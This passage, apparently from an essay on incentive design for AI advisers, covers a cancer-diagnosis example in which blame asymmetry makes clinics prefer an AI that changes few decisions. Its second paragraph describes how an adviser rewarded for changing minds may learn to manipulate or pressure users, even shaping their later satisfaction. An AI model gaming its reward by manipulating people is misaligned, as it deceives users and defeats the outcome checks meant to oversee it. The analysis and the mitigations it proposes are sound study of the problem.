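The people who buy an adviser may also have reasons to prefer one that changes little. Lehner and Yeo add blame to their cancer example. They assume an 80% chance that somebody will notice when the AI causes a doctor to miss a cancer, but only a 1% chance that anybody will notice when it helps to find one. The AI raises the benefit from better diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale, but blame reduces the clinic's own total to 0.15, so the clinic would be better off without the AI even though it helps patients. The numbers are invented,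 but an AI that never changed a diagnosis would never attract this kind of blame. Clinics could reduce the imbalance by reviewing the AI's successes as routinely as its failures.

Finally, an adviser rewarded for changing people's minds may learn to manipulate them. In the donation experiment, a chatbot scored on how much it changed people's minds would have had an incentive to pressure them, and no outcome could have shown that it was wrong. Rewarding only changes that lead to better outcomes removes much of this incentive when the outcome is one that persuasion can't alter, such as a correct diagnosis. It offers less protection when the outcome is the user's later satisfaction, because an adviser that can change a decision may also be able to change how the person feels about it. For questions of taste or values, it is safer not to reward changed minds at all.
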